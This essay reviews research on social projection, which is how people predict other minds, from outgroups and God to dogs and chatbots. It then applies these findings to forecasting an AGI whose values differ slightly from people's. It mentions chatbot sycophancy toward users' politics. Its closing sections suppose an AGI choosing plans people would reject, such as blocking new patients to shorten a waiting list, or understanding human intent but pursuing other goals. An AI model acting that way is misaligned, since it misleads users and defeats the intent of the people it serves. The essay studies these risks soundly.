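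Charlotte Morris, a trial consultant who responded to the article, has noticed something similar among potential jurors. She warns lawyers not to count on sympathy from a juror who has been through the same thing as their client, though lawyers often hope for it. A juror may say that their mother once sued someone, but only wanted her bills paid and never asked for money for pain and suffering. For that juror, the difference in attitude outweighs the shared experience. This is one consultant's impression, but it fits the bus-stop result.

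### Doubts about similarity

The evidence for Ames's theory is weaker than its popularity suggests. In *Strategies for the inference of mental states*, Ishii and Takezawa (2017) ran four replications of his work, and in all four, participants projected consistently no matter how similar to themselves they thought the target was.

People may also project more onto groups that cooperate with their own. In two experiments, one with fictitious groups and one with real ones, Riketta et al. led people to think that an outgroup was either cooperating or competing with their own group. People judged the outgroup to be more like themselves when they thought it was cooperating. The effect did not depend on how similar people thought the two groups were, or on whether they came to see both groups as one.

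Political opponents and rival universities differ from the people judging them and also compete with them, so studies that used these groups can't show whether difference or competition reduces projection. Competition may be the main cause. If so, people may project more onto a foreigner with strange habits who is helping them than onto a neighbour running for the other party.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Robbins and Krueger compared groups that people belonged to with groups they didn't, whereas Ishii and Takezawa looked at how similar a target seemed. The difference between ingroups and outgroups is probably real, since dozens of studies support it. The claim that people switch between two methods according to perceived similarity is much less certain.

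### Non-human minds

People readily attribute human characteristics, motives and emotions to animals, machines and gods, which is called anthropomorphism. They would do this very little if projection depended only on similarity. In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed a three-factor theory of when people anthropomorphize and when they don't.

The first factor, elicited agent knowledge, is the knowledge that comes to mind. People know what it is like to be a person, and knew it long before they learned anything about bats or computers. They don't know what it is like to be any other kind of agent. So when they reason about a non-human mind, they start from what they know about themselves and other people, and correct it if they know something better and think to use it. A beekeeper and a visitor to the hive might both start by thinking that the bees are angry, but the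 beekeeper might then remember what actually makes bees sting, which the visitor doesn't know.

The second factor, effectance motivation, is the desire to understand and predict what an agent will do. A driver may begin to call a car stubborn if it starts only on some mornings, but has little reason to think about what a reliable car "wants". The third, sociality motivation, is the desire for company. By this account, someone who lives alone should be more inclined to see a cat as a friend than someone who often has visitors.

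The first factor resembles anchoring and adjustment. The other two affect how much a person wants to find a human-like mind, and have little to do with whether one is there. For example, people may attribute moods to a car because it is unreliable, but its unreliability doesn't give it moods.

Anthropomorphism is also broader than social projection. Someone who thinks a parrot is jealous may be imagining how they would feel in its cage, or relying on a general idea of how people behave. These approaches can give different answers when that person is unusual. Much of the evidence doesn't separate them, but a study of religious believers came close to doing so.

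### What believers think God believes

Epley, Converse, Delbosc and colleagues (2009), in *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric*, reported seven studies of how religious Americans judge God's opinions. The first four surveyed rail commuters in Boston, students at the University of Chicago and a nationally representative group of adults. People gave their own views on issues such as abortion, same-sex marriage, the death penalty and the Iraq War. They also estimated the views of God and of various people, including the average American, George W. Bush (whose positions were well known) and Bill Gates (whose positions mostly weren't). According to Yong (2009), in *Creating God in one's own image*, people's own views in every survey matched those they attributed to God more closely than those they attributed to any of the humans.

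A correlation like this could also arise because believers take their views from what they think God wants. The researchers asked for people's own views first, and then asked about God and the others in random order, but years of religious teaching may already have shaped those views. So in two experiments they changed people's own views and checked whether the views people attributed to God changed too.

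In one study, 145 people read arguments about affirmative action. Some read a strong argument for it, that it counters bias in the workplace, and a weak argument against it. Others read a strong argument against it, that it amounts to reverse discrimination, and a weak argument for it, that the celebrities Britney Spears and Paris Hilton supported it. People who read the strong argument for affirmative action came to support it more, and also thought God supported it more.

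A strong argument might reasonably change someone's view of what God thinks, since an all-knowing being would presumably have heard it already. The other experiment is harder to explain this way. In it, 59 people wrote a speech about the death penalty and delivered it to a camera, some arguing for their own position and some against it. Giving a speech tends to move people towards the position they have just argued, and it did so here, although nobody gave the speakers any new information. Their estimates of God's view moved in the same direction, but their estimates of other people's views did not.

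Even a perfectly careful believer would show some of this pattern, because anyone who is certain that God is never wrong can't consistently think that the death penalty is just and that God considers it unjust. If they change their own view, they also have to change their view of what God thinks. This makes the study a less clear example of bias than the curse of knowledge experiments, in which the predictor's information was plainly irrelevant to the target. But the believers could also have stayed consistent by keeping their estimate of God's view fixed and not letting the speech change their own, whereas on average they changed both.

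In the last study, 17 people in a brain scanner gave their own views, God's and the average American's on issues such as euthanasia and universal health care. The medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is usually more active when people think about themselves than about others, was about as active for God's views as for their own, and less active for the average American's. This fits the other results but adds little to them, because the group was small, the region is active in many kinds of thinking, and people who give the same answers for God as for themselves would probably show similar activity anyway.

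According to the University of Chicago's announcement of the study, the researchers accept that God's presumed views may still guide people who are unsure of their own. The participants were almost all American Christians, so believers elsewhere might respond differently, but the suspicion that people model their gods on themselves is very old. *The faces of God in America* quotes the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who wrote in the sixth century BC that if horses could draw, they would draw their gods as horses.

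The result counts against the idea that projection depends only on similarity. An eternal, all-knowing God without a body is far less like an American than another American is, yet people projected onto God more. One likely reason is the lack of other evidence. A president has a public record and pollsters can ask Americans what they think, but, as Epley remarked, "Religious agents don't lend themselves to public polling". Believers can consult scripture, clergy or prayer, but different denominations get very different answers from these sources. A lack of evidence can't be the whole explanation, because people didn't know much about Bill Gates's views either. They may have guessed his views from what they knew of rich businessmen, and they had less reason to want him on their side.

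### The guilty look in dogs

Experimenters can test some claims about dogs, unlike claims about God's opinion of the death penalty, because they can check what a dog did, such as whether it ate a piece of ham. Many owners say their dog looks guilty when it has done something forbidden, even before they have found the damage. They see the dog avoid their eyes or slink away, as a person might when ashamed, and conclude that it knows it broke a rule.

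Alexandra Horowitz tested this in 2009. Owners told their dogs not to take a piece of food and then left the room. Either the dog ate the food or the experimenter took it away. When the owners came back, some scolded the dog and others greeted it warmly. Dogs showed more of the guilty look when they were scolded, whether or not they had eaten the food. Among the scolded dogs, the look was more intense in those that had not eaten it. Horowitz concluded that the look is best understood as a fearful response to scolding.

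Some owners insist that their dog looks guilty before they have said a word. In a 2012 follow-up by Hecht and colleagues, owners did somewhat better than chance at judging whether their dog had eaten the food. But they had seen the dog in an earlier trial and could have guessed from what it did then. When the researchers limited the analysis to owners more likely to be relying on how the dog was behaving at the time, the owners could not reliably tell whether it had eaten the food.

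Ostojić, Tkalčić and Clayton (2015), in *Are owners' reports of their dogs' 'guilty look' influenced*, removed this clue by deciding at random which dogs would have the chance to eat. They tested 96 dogs and their owners in Croatia, usually with a piece of ham. In half the trials, the experimenter put out food again before the owner returned, so there was no evidence of a theft. The owners watched their dogs for ten seconds without speaking to or touching them, then said whether they thought the dog had eaten the food.

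| | Owners who thought their dog had eaten it |
|---|---|
| Dog ate it, food back in place | 15 of 24 |
| Dog ate it, food missing | 11 of 24 |
| Experimenter took it, food back in place | 11 of 24 |
| Experimenter took it, food missing | 15 of 24 |

Altogether, 26 of the 48 owners whose dogs had eaten the ham thought their dogs had eaten it, as did 26 of the 48 owners whose dogs had not. Half of the 96 owners were right, which is no better than chance.

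Ostojić and her co-authors note that the experimenter's presence may have affected the dogs. A dog might have forgotten the order once a stranger took over, and when a dog hesitated, the experimenter tapped near the food, which the dog could have taken as permission. The study shows that owners couldn't detect the misdeed from their dogs' behavior, but not that dogs never feel guilt. It also didn't measure whether the owners were projecting, and they may have learned the idea of a guilty look from other dog owners. But projection would produce this kind of mistake, because a dog's response to an angry voice resembles how a person acts when ashamed.

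Dogs look guilty whenever their owners scold them, which seems to confirm the owners' belief that the dogs feel guilty. Even after years with a dog, an owner could discover the mistake only by scolding it when they knew it was innocent, and few have reason to do that.

### A target that resembles people on most points

None of these studies used a target that closely resembled the predictor but had a few hidden differences. The conclusions here about such a target are therefore inferences that depend on people projecting more onto minds that seem more like their own.

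A simple model shows what to expect. Let *m* be the share of points on which the target would answer as the predictor would, and let *d* be the size of the difference on each of the other points. Suppose that people judge similarity overall, as the students at the bus stop seem to have done, and project with a weight equal to *m* on every point. As in the original formula, assume that the rest of the prediction is accurate. Then:

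**error on each point of difference = m × d**

**average error over all points = (1 − m) × m × d**

If *d* is 100, the errors are:

| Share of points that match | Error on each point of difference | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 9 |

The average error is the same for the first and last targets. The predictor makes a small error on nine points out of ten for the strange target, but for the familiar one is exactly right on nine points and almost completely misses the one real difference. Someone who compared only the averages would see no reason to trust one set of predictions less than the other.

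The weight won't actually equal *m*, and the model makes predictions about strange targets look more accurate than they are, since people rarely have accurate information about an alien mind to use in place of their own. But the error on a point of difference still rises with similarity as long as people project more onto similar targets and apply the same weight to every point.

Experience may not help much either. If Gordon is right that people treat others as copies of themselves until a prediction fails, they will have little reason to reconsider when the other mind matches theirs nine times out of ten. When a prediction does fail, they may decide that the other mind is odd, as the students who refused to wear the sandwich board seem to have done.

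Ishii and Takezawa's results are the main reason for doubt. If people project equally onto everyone, they would miss a familiar, similar mind's few differences about as often as they miss anyone else's, though they would still miss many of them.

In the bus-stop experiment, one conspicuous difference was enough to stop students from projecting even a feeling that they and the hiker would certainly have shared. A brain-like AGI would differ from people in some very conspicuous ways, such as having no human body. Someone who noticed mainly those differences might not project at all, and so miss any motives the AGI did share with people. Someone who had worked with it every day might project too much, particularly if cooperation encourages projection, as Riketta et al. found.

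## Experiments on people predicting AI systems

People's predictions about chatbots are easier to check than their predictions about gods or dogs, because researchers can ask a chatbot and a person the same question, then see how well people predict the chatbot's answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) did this with choices that have no correct answer, such as how much money to give to a stranger.

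### Predicting a chatbot's choices

In January 2025, He and colleagues recruited 300 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person made nine choices involving tokens worth a tenth of a cent. Two were gambles, and one was whether to wait longer for a larger payment. Four were dictator games, in which a player decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger, who has no say. One was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the last, everyone picked a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average won.

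The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot had chosen in the same nine situations and one new one. They read the chatbot's exact instructions, which were to decide for a busy human user and included no information about the user's tastes. Each prediction within 10% of the chatbot's average answer earned 10 cents. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the participants didn't know this.

| Choice | People's average | Average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average | r | ρ |
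|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet from 100 tokens, 35% chance to triple it | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.154 | 0.368 |
| Bet from 200 tokens, 50% chance to get 2.5 times as much | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 | 0.161 | 0.442 |
| Tokens in 60 days worth as much as 150 in 30 days | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 | 0.145 | 0.459 |
| Gift from 100 tokens | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.204 | 0.347 |
| Gift from 300 tokens | 80.4 | 90.4 | 142.6 | 0.161 | 0.435 |
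| Gift from 100 tokens, doubled for the recipient | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 0.105 | 0.493 |
| Gift from 100 tokens, halved for the recipient | 27.9 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 0.170 | 0.383 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 0.130 | 0.149 |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.078 | 0.401 |

The last two columns measure anthropomorphic projection, which means expecting the AI to choose as people on average would, and self-projection, which means expecting it to choose as one personally would. *Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions* (2025), a plan registered before data collection, sets out both measures.

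The first measure, *r*, compares the average prediction with the two averages it could resemble:

**r = 1 − (distance to the AI's average) ÷ (distance to the AI's average + distance to people's average)**

An *r* of 0 means that the prediction equals people's own average choice, and an *r* of 1 means that it equals the AI's. In the game with doubled gifts, people gave 28.92 tokens on average and predicted that the AI would give 32.61, but it gave 64.02. The prediction was 31.41 tokens below the AI's average, and people's own average was 35.10 below it, so *r* is 1 − 31.41/35.10, or about 0.105. Across the nine choices, *r* ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. Without the 33 participants who had copied text from the page, some of whom may have asked a chatbot for help, the range was 0.05 to 0.17.

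Because *r* uses only distances, it doesn't show whether people's predictions moved from their own choice toward the AI's or away from it. In the first gamble, people bet 32.0 tokens on average and expected the AI to bet 36.5, but it bet 11.8. Their predictions moved away from the AI's answer, even though the *r* of 0.154 looks like a small step toward it. In the other eight choices, predictions moved toward the AI's answer, but never by more than about a fifth of the distance. People had some idea of how a chatbot differs from a person, but greatly underestimated the difference.

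The second measure, *ρ* (rho), is the slope of a line relating each person's prediction to their own choice. In the doubled-gift game it was 0.493, so a person who gave 10 tokens more than another typically predicted that the AI would give about 5 more. Across the nine choices it ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 and was always clearly above zero. People sometimes choose carelessly, which makes the estimated slope too flat. When He and colleagues corrected for this in the gambles and dictator games, the estimates rose to between 0.41 and 0.55.

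Their model combines the two measures:

**predicted AI choice = people's average + ρ × (own choice − people's average) + r × (AI's average − people's average)**

In the doubled-gift game, someone who gives 50 tokens should predict 28.92 + 0.493 × 21.08 + 0.105 × 35.10, or about 43, while someone who gives nothing should predict about 18. Their predictions for the same chatbot differ by 25 tokens, and both are far too low.

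The original formula for the projection weight assumes that whatever doesn't come from the predictor's own answer is accurate. If that were true here, *r* and *ρ* would add up to 1, but they add up to between 0.28 and 0.60. Ames's idea that people combine their own answer with a stereotype fits these results better. In the doubled-gift game, the averages imply that people gave a weight of 0.493 to their own choice and the rest to a stereotype of an AI that gives about 36 tokens. The stereotype was wrong by 28 tokens, so projecting less would have helped only a little.

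Participants might have remembered their choices from the first part and repeated them as predictions. The tenth situation, a gift from 200 tokens, tests this because nobody had made that choice. People who had been more generous in the other dictator games still expected the AI to be more generous. Their gifts from 100 tokens accounted for 18% of the variation in their predictions, compared with 4% and 1% for their bets in the two gambles. People seem to have attributed their own generosity to the chatbot rather than just repeating a number they remembered. Someone could have remembered giving a quarter of 100 tokens and predicted a quarter of 200, but that would also be projection.

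### Comparisons with other people and other models

In September 2025, He and colleagues asked 300 new people to make the same nine choices and predict the average choice of other participants. Projection onto the AI was on average 0.87 times as strong as projection onto people, with ratios from 0.63 to 1.24. The second group was older on average (44 compared with 37) and gave less in the dictator games, so small differences between the two studies may not mean much. But people clearly still projected when the target was a machine. This agrees with Ishii and Takezawa's finding that people project about equally onto similar and dissimilar targets.

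People predicted each other much more accurately, however. In the doubled-gift game, they predicted 24.5 tokens, and the true average was 20.7. Starting from what a typical person would do works well for predicting typical people, but it missed GPT-4o's average by 31 tokens.

Experience with AI did not clearly reduce projection. People who used AI tools at least two days a week had a *ρ* about 0.06 lower than others, but chance could easily explain the difference. Even the largest reduction reasonably consistent with the data, about 0.16, would only lower a typical *ρ* from 0.4 to 0.24. People who had used a text chatbot projected slightly more than those who hadn't, and a paid subscription made no difference. None of these groups predicted GPT-4o's choices more accurately, perhaps because the usual uses of a chatbot, such as writing e-mails, reveal little about how it would divide money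 with a stranger.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and the values of *r* depend heavily on which model people are predicting. He and colleagues also asked three other models from the same period the same questions. When dividing 100 tokens, GPT-4o gave away 48.9 on average, GPT-4o-mini 31.4, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 88.9 and Gemini 1.5 Flash none. People's average prediction of 31.7 therefore has an *r* of 0.94 for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.07 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, although the beliefs behind it are the same. Since participants didn't know which chatbot they were predicting, some of their error was unavoidable.

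Chatbots and people differ in other games too. *General Social Agents* (2025) repeated six dictator games in which players chose between two fixed ways of dividing money. An AI without special instructions strongly favoured the option labelled "Right" in nearly all of them, while people's choices were more balanced.

He and colleagues calculated *ρ* only from people's choices and predictions, so its value doesn't depend on what the AI chose. They therefore expect self-projection to persist as the technology changes. That seems likely as long as people have little else to base their predictions on. If a newer model's habits became common knowledge, people might rely less on their own choices, as Engelmann and Strobel's participants did when they could easily read what others had chosen.

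### How better alignment can leave users worse off

These errors matter when people decide whether to let an AI act for them. He and colleagues modelled this decision with a user who can make their usual choice, spend effort to learn the best choice, or delegate the choice to an AI. The loss from a wrong choice is the square of the error.

Suppose a user has to decide how much to give to a charity without knowing how effective it is, and the loss from a donation is the square of its distance in dollars from the ideal amount. If the ideal amount has a standard deviation of $4 around the user's usual donation, always giving the usual amount has an average loss of 16. Researching the charity leads to the ideal donation, but the effort also counts as a loss. The AI has full information about the charity but always gives *b* dollars too much, so delegating has a loss of *b*². A user with anthropomorphic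 projection expects an error of only *r* × *b*, and so a loss of *r*² × *b*².

If *r* is 0.5, three versions of the AI compare as follows:

| The AI's error | True cost of delegating | Cost the user expects | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | 81 | 20.25 | Never delegates |
| $7 | 49 | 12.25 | Delegates if research would cost more than 12.25 |
| $3 | 9 | 2.25 | Delegates if research would cost more than 2.25 |

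The biased user expects delegating to the first AI to be worse than making the usual donation, so they avoid it and their loss is never above 16. The second AI is closer to what the user wants in every case, so they sometimes delegate to it, and then their loss is 49. The improvement makes them think the AI is good enough to use when it isn't yet. A user with accurate beliefs would avoid both AIs, so the change wouldn't hurt them. The third AI is worth using, but the biased user still relies on it when easy research would be better.

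The values of *r* in the experiment were much lower than 0.5. If *r* were 0.1, a user would expect a hundredth of the true loss and would consider delegating to systems with much larger errors.

Self-projection has a similar effect, even when the AI's choice is exactly right for the average person. Suppose a user would ideally give $5 more than the average person in every case, and *ρ* is 0.4. The user expects the AI's choice to be only $3 too low, a squared error of 9, so they sometimes delegate even though the true squared error is 25. Someone who would give $7 more expects the AI's choice to be $4.20 too low, a squared error of 17.64. That is worse than the 16 for their usual donation, so they never delegate. The person with more unusual tastes ends up better off because they can tell that the AI's choice wouldn't suit them.

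Nobody in the study delegated a choice, so the experiment supports the model's assumptions about beliefs but doesn't test its predictions about behaviour. The model also covers only a single decision. A donor who checked the results might notice the overpayments and stop delegating.

### One's own choice as evidence about an AI

He and colleagues call self-projection a misperception, because GPT-4o's average answer was the same whoever was predicting it. But a positive *ρ* may be rational. Dawes argued that a person's own choice is evidence about the population that person comes from, and chatbots learn from huge amounts of human writing. So people who choose differently could reasonably make different predictions about the same chatbot.

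The prisoner's dilemma allows a rough check because it has only two options. People who cooperated predicted an AI cooperation rate 14.9 percentage points higher than defectors did. For someone who knows nothing else, the justified gap is *s*/3, where *s* is the probability that the target belongs to the same population as they do. A 14.9-point gap would therefore be reasonable for someone who put *s* at about 45%. That is high for an AI, but not absurd for one trained on human text.

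The case is weaker for the other choices. If a person's choice is evidence about an AI only because it is evidence about people in general, the justified *ρ* for the AI equals the justified *ρ* for people multiplied by how closely the AI's choices follow people's. Projecting 0.87 times as much onto the AI as onto people would make sense if its choices followed people's very closely. The four chatbots' average gifts ranged from 0 to 89 tokens, which is little reason to expect that, though participants had no way to know this. People often project too much even onto other people, so part of the *ρ* for AI is probably excessive for the same reason. The experiment can't show how much, because it didn't measure what else participants believed about chatbots.

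Outside the laboratory, an AI often has some information about its user. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that models trained on human preferences learn to agree with users' stated beliefs, a tendency called sycophancy. It also cites a 2026 study by Törnberg and Schimmel, who found that AI systems accommodated conservative users more than liberal ones when the prompt stated the user's identity.

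*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tested whether ChatGPT adjusts its answers to a user's politics when it has to infer them. The researchers used ChatGPT's custom instructions and memory to supply opinions typical of Republican or Democratic voters, then asked eight questions on other topics. The answers varied with the inferred politics. When ChatGPT had no information about the user, its answers were most similar to the ones it gave left-leaning users.

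With such a system, a user's own opinion may be good evidence of the answer they will get but poor evidence of what anyone else will get. A conservative who finds that a chatbot usually agrees with them could be quite wrong about what it will tell a liberal neighbour. People who had used text chatbots projected slightly more in He and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because they were used to being agreed with. But the political studies measured chatbots' answers, not users' predictions of them, so they don't show whether people expect an AI to share their politics.

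### Predicting what an AI can do

When people predict an AI's abilities, they tend to assume that whatever is hard for people is hard for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests to adults online and to ChatGPT 3.5. The adults got 67% right and ChatGPT got 82%. The share of people who failed a problem barely predicted whether ChatGPT would fail it, since ChatGPT missed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty for people.

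A group of 911 people predicted ChatGPT's chance of solving various problems, and 222 others predicted a randomly chosen person's. Difficulty was measured as the percentage of people who failed a problem. For every 10-point increase in difficulty, the predicted chance of success fell by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's actual success rate barely fell as difficulty rose, so people overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

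Dreyfuss and Raux describe this with a formula of the same form as the projection weight, where *λ* (lambda) is the strength of the projection:

**perceived difficulty for the AI = (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI + λ × difficulty for people**

The slope for ChatGPT was half as steep as the slope for a person. This might mean that *λ* is about a half, or only that people think computers are better at mathematics, in which case *λ* could be higher. The second explanation is possible because the most optimistic tenth of those predicting a person gave almost the same slope as those predicting ChatGPT (3.5 points).

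The same assumption affects what people learn from an AI's successes and failures. People raised their estimates of ChatGPT's ability more when they saw it solve a hard problem than an easy one, and lowered them more when it failed an easy problem than a hard one. This is sensible with a student, because a student who fails an easy problem will probably fail the hard ones too. But ChatGPT's failure on an easy problem was no more informative than its failure on a hard one.

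In another experiment, 117 people decided 60 times whether a human or an AI should solve a problem, and saw the result each time. Humans solved 78% of the problems that were easy for people and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. When the researchers presented the AI as human-like, with a name and answers it appeared to type, 55% of participants learned this policy from the feedback and 34% gave the AI both kinds of problem. When they presented it as a "black box", 73% learned the policy and 15% gave it both kinds.

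The researchers also tested real errors by a chatbot that advises parents. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, neither an answer about where to install the seat nor one about the best brand of baby food helps, but a person might make only the first mistake. About 450 current or expecting parents saw human-like errors of the first kind, and a similar number saw strange errors of the second kind. Other parents had rated both kinds as equally useless. Afterwards, 49% of those who saw the human-like errors chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, so the strange errors led some parents to reject a good system.

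Dreyfuss and Raux argue that this kind of projection need not be a simple bias, because people who know little about an AI may fall back on what they know about humans. He et al. suggest the same for self-projection. If so, good information about the system should help more than a general warning against treating it as human.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw whether it had answered a different question correctly, and then estimated again. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments about questions from 79 kinds of task, from chemistry to moral philosophy. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, they often gave reasons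 that would make sense if they were judging a person, such as that the model "had a problem with an easy question".

Such inferences can make a better model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first model fail at both kinds of calculus will use it only for arithmetic, and it will always be right. A user who sees the second solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all three. If they use it equally for each, it will be wrong a third of the time. As with He and colleagues' charity donor, the improvement leads people to use the system where they shouldn't.

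To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues trained a statistical model on the participants' judgments and used it to predict what people would believe about eight language models. They scored how well those beliefs matched the models' actual answers. For a user who needs to be only 50% confident before relying on a model, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569. For a user who needs to be 99% confident, GPT-4 had the lowest score, 0.379, and a much smaller model called Alpaca had the highest, 0.392. The result suggests that more capable models don't automatically become easier to predict. It is weaker evidence that they become harder to predict, because the difference between 0.379 and 0.392 is small and the scores depend on simulated beliefs.

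In a small follow-up, participants judged answers without knowing whether they came from a person or a language model. When participants were confident that the next answer would be right, it was right more often if it came from a person. The comparison used only high-school chemistry and one kind of logic puzzle, and the human answers came from 15 people.

### Expecting an AI to be different

When asked directly, people don't usually describe AI systems as human-like. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated the minds and moral capacities of many AI systems and gave all of them low to moderate mental agency. The system with the highest moral rating, Tesla's self-driving car, scored about the same as a chimpanzee and below an adult human. People may still use themselves as a guide to systems they rate this way. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*,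 Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) suggest that people may respond to a computer as if it had a human-like mind even when they know it is a computer, because fluent language normally comes from a person.

People also treat an AI differently depending on what they think it is. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), people played repeated rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with opponents they believed were human, a language model or a program following fixed rules. Early in the game, they cooperated less when they thought the opponent was a rule-following program than when they thought it was a language model. When they thought the opponent was human, they first tried to work out its character. They reacted with little emotion when the supposed rule-following program betrayed them, because they thought it was only following its code.

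*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) found a clearer case of people expecting an AI to be unlike other people. In groups of three, 72 students played a game in which each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the others to do the same, they all choose zero, because any higher average gives someone a reason to go lower. People usually choose much higher numbers. The students averaged 29 against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Half of them chose a lower number against the chatbots, and those who chose zero said they expected the chatbots to reason well and cooperate.

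Both chatbots chose 50, which takes hardly any strategic reasoning. The students' mistake did not hurt them, since any number below 50 would have beaten both. The chatbots were old models (ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2). GPT-4o averaged 24 in the version run by He and colleagues, which is much closer to what the students expected. Participants in that study made the opposite mistake and expected GPT-4o to choose 48.6, almost the same as people's own average.

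The lower numbers came mainly from students who did well on separate reasoning tasks, including a two-player version of the game in which zero is never a worse choice than any other. These students may have been projecting too, since they knew that zero was the theoretical answer and assumed that a chatbot would know it, though they didn't assume this about their fellow students. Someone can therefore expect an AI to be quite unlike most people and still be using their own mind to predict it.

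## How these errors would distort forecasts of an AGI with slightly different values

Nobody has yet checked people's forecasts of an AGI against its behaviour, so the case for expecting errors combines psychological findings about people with arguments about how minds could differ. Many of those arguments go back to essays that the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in the late 2000s, which are now on the website Read the Sequences.

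*Humans in Funny Suits* begins with the aliens of television science fiction, who look like people in costume and also think like people. Yudkowsky argues that a human brain is too complicated for anyone to predict from general principles. People can predict one another only because they have similar brains and can put their own into roughly the other person's state. Someone who has been angry can guess what an angry man will do next without knowing how anger works. Yudkowsky calls this empathic inference, which is another name for mental simulation, and argues that we evolved to rely on it because the only minds our ancestors had to predict in detail were human.

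Predicting another mind by imagining ourselves in its place fails when that mind has an emotion we have never felt, or lacks one we take for granted. Yudkowsky compares this to trying to picture a world with four dimensions of space. Someone can describe such a world to us, but we can't rewire our visual cortex to see it.

Heal and Goldman had already made relevant similarity a condition of simulation. Yudkowsky adds that people rarely notice when a target doesn't meet it. People who say they don't assume everyone is like them are usually thinking of differences in mood, belief and personality, which are all variations on a human brain. The chatbot experiments by He and colleagues support his point, because people projected their own choices onto a machine almost as strongly as onto other people. But the experiments don't show that an AGI would be as strange as his aliens. His essays mostly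 describe a machine that calculates which action best serves a fixed goal, whereas today's chatbots learn from enormous amounts of human writing and may resemble us more.

Projection can make people optimistic or pessimistic about an AGI. *Empathic Inference*, a wiki entry started by the LessWrong user joaolkf, notes that some people who put themselves in an AI's shoes conclude that a superintelligence must be benevolent, and others that it must be malignant. A person who expects an AGI to resent its makers is attributing a human emotion to it, and so is one who expects it to be grateful. But if the AGI's values are close to the forecaster's, the effect is more predictable, because projection makes the few real differences look smaller than they are.

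### Plans that never come to mind

*Anthropomorphic Optimism* describes how some biologists before 1966 mistakenly believed that predators would restrain their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey, because groups that showed restraint would do better. Michael J. Wade later created laboratory conditions in which selection did act on whole groups of *Tribolium*, a small beetle. The adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, instead of restraining their breeding.

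Yudkowsky attributes the mistake to how people search for plans. There are so many possible plans that a brain saves effort by never forming most of the bad ones. A tribe facing a shortage might agree to have one child per couple. The idea of having as many children as possible and eating one another's daughters wouldn't come up, so nobody would need to reject it. But a plan that ranks low for people can rank high for a different process. Genes for cannibalism could spread easily among the beetles, where genes for restraint would have died out.

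Suppose a hospital asks an AGI to shorten its waiting list. A manager guessing the AGI's plan will think of longer opening hours and better scheduling. Making it harder for new patients to register would also shorten the list, but a decent manager may never think of that, and so never ask whether the AGI would object to it. This oversight is worse than the errors the projection weight describes, because a forecaster with a weight of 0.9 still moves a tenth of the way from their own answer to the AGI's, while one who hasn't thought of a plan doesn't allow for it at all.

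It is unclear how often people make this error about AI. Participants in the chatbot experiments gave an amount or chose between given options, so the results can't show whether people fail to think of an option. The biologists are a real case, but only one, and the account comes from a critic. They also had theoretical arguments for their view. People can think of horrible plans when they try, as crime novelists do. There is better evidence for a milder error, in which people think of the plan but, because they would refuse it themselves, underestimate the chance that an AI would choose it. The false consensus effect would lead us to expect this milder error.

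Yudkowsky also doubts that pointing out the error would help. He predicts that a biologist who is told that evolution doesn't reason like a person will look for another reason why foxes that breed less should outbreed the rest, rather than start again from scratch. The new argument no longer relies on projection, but it has the same conclusion. People may well do the same with AGI, though someone who wants an AGI to be kind might still find a good reason to think it will be.

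### Knowing what people mean

People who give an AGI instructions will probably leave things out, because speakers hear the unstated conditions in their own words, much as Newton's tappers heard the melody. Someone who tells an AGI to empty a warehouse by Friday may not add that the goods should not be destroyed. There is strong evidence that people make this error, but it comes from listeners who lacked the information. An AGI that had read most of what people have written would usually know that the owner wants the goods.

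In Madarász's formula, the error shrinks as the target becomes more likely to know. With a ρ of 0.3, someone who should put that chance at 95% puts it at 96.5%, which is too small an error to matter much.

With a very capable AGI, a different mistake becomes more important. The forecaster correctly expects the AGI to understand what we meant, but wrongly concludes that it will therefore do what we meant. Rob Bensinger, another writer on AI risk, answered this with the phrase "the genie knows, but doesn't care". He imagines someone who asks a superintelligence to fulfil their values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The wisher reasons that the disaster can't have happened, because the superintelligence can't have been too stupid to understand or too weak to help, and nobody built it to hate them. They overlook the possibility that it understood perfectly and had a different goal.

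Bensinger sees a problem with telling an AI, while it is still simple, to adopt our values once it is clever enough to understand them. The designers, he argues, have to build this instruction into the early system using their own imperfect account of our values. That system isn't clever enough to correct their mistakes, and a cleverer later version will correct them only if its existing goals lead it to.

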